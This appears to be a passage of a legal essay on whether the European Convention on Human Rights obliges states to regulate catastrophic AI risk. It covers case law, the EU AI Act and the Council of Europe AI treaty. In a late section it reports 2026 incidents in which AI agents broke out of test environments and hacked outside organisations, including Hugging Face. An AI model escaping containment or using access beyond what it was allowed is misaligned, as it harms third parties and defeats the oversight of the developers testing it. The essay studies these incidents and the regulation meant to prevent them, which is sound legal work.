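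If the association did get standing, Article 8 would be easier to use than Article 2. As in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, its complaint would fall within Article 8 almost automatically, and it could complain about possible mass death without saying whose life was in danger. Under Article 2, it would have to answer that question, which the Grand Chamber avoided.

On the merits, an applicant could cite the Council of Europe's own guidance. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, positive obligations may require states to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and to take measures against them, and such obligations can apply even when the threat comes from a private company. The guidance does not bind the Court, and "may" leaves open when states must take these steps. The applicant could also cite *S. and Marper v.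 the United Kingdom* (2008), an Article 8 case about the storage of DNA and fingerprints, against a state that claims to lead the world in AI. The Court said in that case that a state claiming a "pioneer role" in a new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. But the case concerned the police's own handling of people's data, not a failure to regulate companies.

The association would also have to say what the missing law should have contained. Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States’ Positive Obligations*, argues that in cases like *KlimaSeniorinnen*, questions about causation are really questions about what the state's duty requires. Showing that a state's failure to act increased a danger requires some idea of what the state should have done. For climate change, it should have cut emissions, and every tonne matters. If the association's country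 has no frontier AI developer, it is harder to name a law that would have had a real prospect of reducing the risk. The association would have a stronger case against a state where a company trains frontier models.

An association might do better in a national court. A Dutch foundation could try to repeat Urgenda's win against the Dutch state, since the Supreme Court required only a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of harm. If the national courts refused to hear the case, the association could complain to the Strasbourg court under Article 6, the right to a fair trial.

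Case law suggests that it would be difficult to have a claim about catastrophic AI risk examined under Article 8. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), residents near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review its new operating licence. The Strasbourg Court held that Article 6 did not apply because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court was less strict about imminence, but only for future harm that is real and highly probable unless the state acts. Few experts would call extinction from AI highly probable with the confidence that climate scientists have about heatwaves.

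### The dialysis patients

The four patients personally depend on a particular hospital. Suppose a government audit has found that the dialysis unit runs on software that nobody updates any more, that the backups do not work, and that there is no plan for moving patients elsewhere. A cyberattack using AI is a realistic threat, since Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in real attacks.

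Article 8 would almost certainly apply. Like the residents of Milford Haven, the patients could be harmed by an accident described in an official document. They can also cite *I v. Finland* (2008), in which the Court found a breach of Article 8 because a public hospital had not adequately protected a patient's computer records from unauthorised access.

The lower bar on gravity matters for these patients. Suppose the hospital has a one in 20 chance each year of a serious attack, which would shut the unit for five days. Most of the patients would miss a session or travel a long way for treatment, and perhaps one in 100 would die. Each patient's risk of dying in an attack is therefore one in 2,000 a year. The Court might hesitate to call that a real and imminent risk to life. But a one in 20 chance each year of losing access to essential treatment is well above the ordinary hazards of modern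 life, which is all they need to show under Article 8.

The patients would also have a reasonable case under Article 2. As Druzin and colleagues note, the Court requires states to make hospitals take appropriate measures to protect patients' lives, even when there is no specific threat. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the Grand Chamber said that a state may be responsible if a systemic failing in hospital services deprives a patient of life-saving emergency treatment and the authorities knew or ought to have known of that risk. That case concerned a man who had already died, whereas these patients would be asking the Court to apply the same principle while they are still alive. The audit would be their best argument for this.

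AI plays only a modest part in this claim. The patients would have much the same case if the likely attacker were a skilled human working without AI, because AI mainly makes an attack cheaper and therefore more likely. A judgment in their favour would also be about software updates and backups. It could help another applicant show that the Convention covers AI-enabled harm, but it would not address whether a state must supervise the companies that build the models.

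### Gravity does not make up for probability

Anna has to show how likely the end of humanity is, roughly when it might happen, and why she in particular may complain, and Article 8 gives her little or no advantage on those questions. Article 8 does accept potential exposure and cover risks to life as well as to health, as its proponents usually argue. Its lower threshold of gravity also helps people whose feared harm may be too mild for Article 2, such as the patients, but the seriousness of the harm Anna fears would not be in dispute.

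One could answer that the size of the disaster should make up for a low probability. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than from any hazard the Court has considered. Governments reason this way when they decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics. *Hardy and Maile* also gives the argument some support, since the Court seemed to give more weight to the possible consequences than to their probability.

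But the Convention protects individuals, and the Court does not add up their risks when it decides whether an article applies. Anna's own chance of dying is one in 1,000, however many people would die with her. The number of deaths could matter if her claim reached the merits. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court gave Switzerland less latitude partly because the threat was so grave.

Article 8 could still help people who are worried about a catastrophe if they complain about a smaller harm. Smaller harms, such as an attack on a hospital or a week-long regional blackout, are usually more probable and easier to predict. The same failure by the state may contribute to both kinds of harm. For example, if nobody checks what a new model can do before its release, both a blackout and a catastrophe become more likely. Under Article 8, a person who depends on a ventilator at home could complain about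 the risk of a blackout without proving that it would probably kill them. However, the Court would consider measures suited to the blackout, and a government might comply by supplying batteries, which would not reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

An applicant could also rely on *Greenpeace Nordic* and complain that the state has never assessed the danger or told people about it. That complaint avoids some of the dispute about probability, but the applicant still has to show that the activity is closely enough connected with their own life.

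### Whether *Cannavacciuolo* makes Article 2 the better choice

*Cannavacciuolo* looks promising for AI claims because the Court took a precautionary approach under Article 2 itself. After this judgment, a government that has never examined the risks of frontier AI would find it harder to defend itself by arguing that those risks are unproven.

However, the uncertainty in Campania was about whether the waste had made a particular resident ill. Nobody seriously disputed that the waste existed and could kill. In Anna's case, people disagree about whether a deadly AI system beyond human control will ever exist. The residents had also lived with the pollution for decades, whereas nobody has yet lived with such a system.

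Italy's ignorance was also largely its own fault, because it could have tested the soil years earlier. A European government could not settle the probability of human extinction by commissioning a study, but it could find out which companies train frontier models on its territory, what tests they carry out and what has gone wrong. The reasoning in *Cannavacciuolo* would support a duty to ask those questions, if an applicant's claim reached the merits.

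It suits the patients much better. If the health ministry has never checked whether other hospitals could take them during an attack, it can hardly argue that the risk to their lives is uncertain. They would also benefit from the closer scrutiny the Court applied in *Cannavacciuolo*. For them, Article 2 may well be the better article on the merits, and they could rely on Article 8 if the Court finds that the risk to life is not imminent.

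Anna gains nothing from choosing Article 2, because she has to be a victim under either article. The association would do better to build its case around Article 8. All three should still invoke both articles, because the Court can choose between them whatever the applicant prefers, as it did in Tătar v. Romania, and it is more likely to address the right to life if an applicant has argued it.

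## What protection could Article 8 give against catastrophic AI risk?

Suppose the Court agrees to hear an association's complaint that its state lacks an adequate law on frontier AI, and accepts that Article 8 applies. If the state has done almost nothing, the association has a good chance of winning a ruling that the state must regulate developers, enforce the rules and study the danger. But the Court is unlikely to say how safe AI has to be, and very unlikely to stop a company from training a model.

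### Rules that suit the risk

The framework duty would be the easiest to extend to AI. The Court has applied it to waste tips, shipyards and power stations, whether a public body or a private company ran them. The Council of Europe's handbook on AI and human rights, the nearest thing to an official view, supports the extension. According to the handbook, states may have to pass specific laws, provide for sanctions and take practical steps to protect people from foreseeable risks. They can also use national human rights institutions as independent overseers.

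This account is very general and does not mention catastrophic risk. It cites *Osman*, the case about a known attacker, as its authority for practical steps. Under this account, states need only act diligently and reasonably within their resources.

The rules on a dangerous activity must cover its licensing, operation, security and supervision. For a frontier developer, operation and security fairly clearly include measures such as testing models on computers without internet access, guarding them against theft and having a plan to shut them down. It is less clear how the licensing requirement applies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not require a company to get a licence before it trains a general-purpose model. The association could argue that an activity this dangerous needs one. The government could answer that compulsory testing and heavy fines protect people just as well,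 and the Court normally leaves that choice to the state.

### Assessment before the danger begins

In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must assess a potentially dangerous activity before authorising it. This duty is awkward to apply to AI because developing a model may not require authorisation. A town council that approves a data centre might study its noise, water use and electricity use without asking what models the owner will train there. An association bringing a claim would have to argue that the state must first create an approval procedure for AI and then carry out the assessment within it. The case law could be extended in this way, but no judgment has done so.

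In the Norwegian case, the Court could also cite the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which had both said that states must assess projects that could produce significant greenhouse gas emissions (paras 321–324). There are no comparable rulings about AI.

The timing of the assessment would matter too. Norway could postpone its full assessment because oil production needed a separate approval later. A government could similarly propose to assess each AI model just before its release. But in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The association's best argument for an earlier assessment is probably that one just before release may come too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

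An assessment of an oil project must include the expected emissions in tonnes. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe, but an assessment could cover whether a model can break into networks or help someone make a dangerous virus, and how well the developer's safeguards work. The Court does not expect complete data, so these gaps would not excuse a state from making an assessment.

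### What the public could find out

The European Court of Human Rights said in *Greenpeace Nordic* (para 295) that the duty to inform people serves two purposes. It lets people assess and avoid a risk, and it helps to ensure that the authorities weigh the competing interests properly. The first purpose matters little for an AI catastrophe, because nobody can move away from a danger that threatens the whole world, as the women of Manfredonia could consider leaving their town. The second applies fully, because voters and journalists cannot judge a government's AI policy if they do not know what its experts have found.

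Much of the important information belongs to companies. The most useful precedent may be *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), about divers who worked for the North Sea oil industry. The diving companies had their own tables for how quickly a diver could safely return to normal pressure, and apparently kept them confidential for competitive reasons. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because the Norwegian authorities had not ensured that the divers received the information they needed to judge the risk to their health. The association could argue by analogy that a state must make AI companies disclose the results of their safety tests.

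The analogy is imperfect because the divers faced a known type of injury every time they went to work. A state could also withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, since Article 8 allows exceptions for public safety. Article 8 could therefore plausibly extend to a duty to publish serious incidents and summaries of test results, but not to a duty to publish everything.

### Enforcement and revision

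The association would find it easier to prove poor enforcement than a flaw in the rules. The European Court of Human Rights said in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that regulations "serve little purpose if they are not duly enforced" (para 538). If a company reported that its model had escaped from a test and the regulator did nothing for a year, the judges could see the failure without understanding how the model worked. They could also see the failure if a regulator had no right to inspect a laboratory, or no staff who knew how to test a model.

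The duty to keep climate targets up to date also suits AI, whose capabilities change much faster than the climate does. The AI Act, for example, uses computing power to identify models that may pose a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models). The threshold is 10^25 operations during training, as Tech Jacks Solutions notes. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, dangerous models may fall below the threshold. A state that kept such a threshold in its own law despite repeated warnings would have a weak defence to an Article 8 claim.

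Strasbourg proceedings are slow, and the models described in the association's application would probably be obsolete by the time of the judgment. This would not necessarily defeat the application, because in the Swiss case the Court was willing to consider developments after the national proceedings had ended (para 556). The same approach could also help the government if it had passed a law in the meantime.

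### AI has no temperature goal

The main weakness of the association's case is that the European Court of Human Rights would have no agreed standard for judging the state's aims. Most of the reasons the Court gave for reducing Switzerland's latitude over its aims (paras 542–543) do not apply to AI. An AI catastrophe would be at least as grave as climate change, but experts disagree about how likely one is, states have made no commitment comparable to carbon neutrality, and frontier AI is too new for governments to have neglected it for decades.

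The Paris Agreement's temperature goal helped the judges because it leads to figures that someone can check, such as a country's carbon budget.

Suppose European states agreed in a treaty that AI must not carry more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing a million people. A court still could not tell whether a state was meeting that limit, because nobody can yet measure such a probability with any confidence. States would also need an accepted way to measure the risk.

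Without either, a state would probably have a wide margin in choosing both its aims and its means. The parts of the Swiss test about carbon budgets and intermediate targets would have no obvious equivalent for AI. The Court would mostly ask whether the government had studied the danger, listened to the public and acted in reasonable time. A government with a modest AI law, a testing institute and a few published studies might well win, as the United Kingdom did in the case about the gas terminals.

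States could partly fill the gap with narrower rules that experts can check. A law might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. Experts can test a model for that ability without calculating the chance of a catastrophe. The Court also takes a state's own standards seriously, and Switzerland's failure to meet its own target for 2020 counted against it. A specific national rule that the government has ignored could help the association more than a vague international declaration.

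### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The obvious source of a common standard is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024. According to the handbook, the treaty requires states to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, beforehand and throughout an AI system's life. States must follow a method with "concrete and objective criteria", but the treaty leaves them to develop those criteria. It therefore supports a duty to assess AI but does not set a level of acceptable risk.

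The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was not in force in December 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified the treaty, on 15 May. The treaty therefore cannot take effect before February 2027.

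The treaty's signatories include the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. Even after the treaty enters into force, states will be able to choose whether to apply its main obligations to private companies, which develop nearly all frontier AI, or to address the risks through other measures. Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU declared that it would apply the obligations to companies through the AI Act. The Court could cite the treaty as evidence that states recognise a need to assess AI risks, but it could hardly treat the treaty as an accepted commitment comparable to carbon neutrality.

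### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act is more specific than the treaty, and it is already in force. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

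The EU did postpone other parts of the Act in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. They concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so a government could not cite the postponement as a reason for having no rules on frontier AI.

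The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

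Incidents in summer 2026 soon tested these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

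Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act mainly governs models and systems that companies put on the EU market or use there, while these incidents happened during tests. If the Act does not cover such tests, it misses a stage at which a loss of control could begin.

The Act has further limits as a benchmark for the Strasbourg Court. It specifies what developers must do, but sets no probability of catastrophe at which they must stop. Its computing threshold determines which models the stricter rules cover, and a model below it is not necessarily safe. The Act directly binds only the EU's 27 members, which leaves out 19 Council of Europe states, including the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind is headquartered.

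Inside the EU, the Act could even make the association's case harder. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and nobody can sue it in Strasbourg because the EU has not joined the Convention. A member state would reply that it has left the matter to the EU, and might invoke the *Bosphorus* presumption that EU law protects rights adequately, as Austria does in *Müllner*. The counterargument that EU law sets only minimum standards may be weaker for AI, because the Act harmonises the rules and may leave member states little freedom to impose stricter ones on the same models. The association would do better to complain about something the state still controls, such as how it protects hospitals and power grids from attack.

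### Developers in other countries

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and nobody can bring a Convention case against either country. The association also cannot simply add every European state with an AI laboratory to its complaint. Six young people in Portugal tried a similar approach over climate change, suing 32 other states as well as their own. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their case in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the same day it ruled against Switzerland.

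A state owes Convention duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means people on its territory. Exceptionally, it can have duties abroad, mainly where it effectively controls an area or its agents control a person. The applicants argued that control over their "Convention interests" should be enough. On that view, a factory in Poland that worsens heatwaves in Lisbon would bring a resident of Lisbon within Poland's jurisdiction. The Court replied that a state has to control the person, and that the applicants' test would extend its duties to people almost anywhere in the world (paras 205–208).

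The Court reached this result even though it accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions produced on their territory, that those emissions harm people abroad, and that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind" (paras 192–194). So the association cannot rely on the danger of extinction alone to establish a state's jurisdiction over people abroad.

Some of the Court's reasons apply less well to AI. It stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as farming and transport, and that their effects abroad are hard to trace to a particular country. Frontier models come from a few companies, and investigators might be able to trace a disaster to one of them. The Court also left open how it would treat more localised harm across a border (para 167). A French association could argue that a laboratory in London is more like a chemical plant near the border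 than a whole country's traffic. But the United Kingdom would still have no control over the association's members in France, so people living in the United Kingdom would have a much better case.

Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) points out that the ruling leaves a gap in protection and departs from the approach of the Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which focus more on whether a state controls the source of the harm. The Strasbourg Court knew of their approach and declined to follow it.

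The complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. The Court does not see it as its role to establish basic facts. On a technical subject like AI, the association would therefore need a national court to find out what a model did in tests and what the authorities knew about it.

### What a European state could still do

A state can regulate laboratories and data centres on its own territory and set conditions for foreign models sold there. This is why the EU can question two American companies. A state can also be careful about the AI it buys. The Council of Europe's handbook singles out public procurement as an area where the duty to protect people from private companies is particularly important. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, each state has its own share of responsibility whatever the others do (para 202), so a government could not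 use California's action or inaction as an excuse.

The measures would still need a real prospect of reducing the harm, and whether they have one depends on the kind of catastrophe. If criminals in Denmark want to use an American model to attack Danish hospitals, Danish rules on access to the model might stop some of them. If the same model escapes from a data centre in Texas, those rules would make little difference. Article 8 is therefore more useful against misuse than against loss of control, unless the state has a frontier developer of its own.

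The Netherlands may have unusual influence, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that manufacturers need for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government controls the export of those machines. A Dutch association might argue that the government should study what foreign companies will do with chips made on Dutch machines, just as Norway has to count the emissions from Norwegian oil burned abroad. This argument would go far beyond the decided cases, because most chips are never used to train a frontier model.

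### A better law or a halt to training

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want governments to stop companies from training more powerful models, at least for a few years. A judgment under Article 8 is a poor way to get that, because the European Court of Human Rights normally finds a breach and leaves the state to choose the remedy. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court described its judgments as "essentially declaratory" (para 656). A government that lost could introduce compulsory testing and incident reports while its companies went on training larger models. Those measures would still be worth something to the association that brought the case, but its members might be disappointed that the training had not stopped.

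The Court can order interim measures before it decides a case if someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm. It mostly does this to stop deportations. An association that wanted the Court to suspend a training run would have to prove that the danger was imminent, which Article 8 does not otherwise require.

Regulators have stronger powers than the Court. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take a model off the European market but would not stop its developer from training the next one in the United States.

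The association's best argument for a halt would be that nothing else works. The UN's scientific panel has warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and a state cannot meet its duty with measures it knows are useless. But the government could point to less drastic options, such as stricter security or slower releases, and produce experts who consider them adequate. In *Hardy and Maile* the Court declined to choose between experts, and it would probably decline again.

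*Taşkın*, the Turkish gold-mine case, offers a more promising route. The Court found a breach because the authorities had let a mine operate after a Turkish court ruled against its permit. In an AI case, the association would first have to win an order from a national court or regulator telling a company to stop training a model. If the government then let the training continue, the association could ask the Strasbourg Court to enforce the order.
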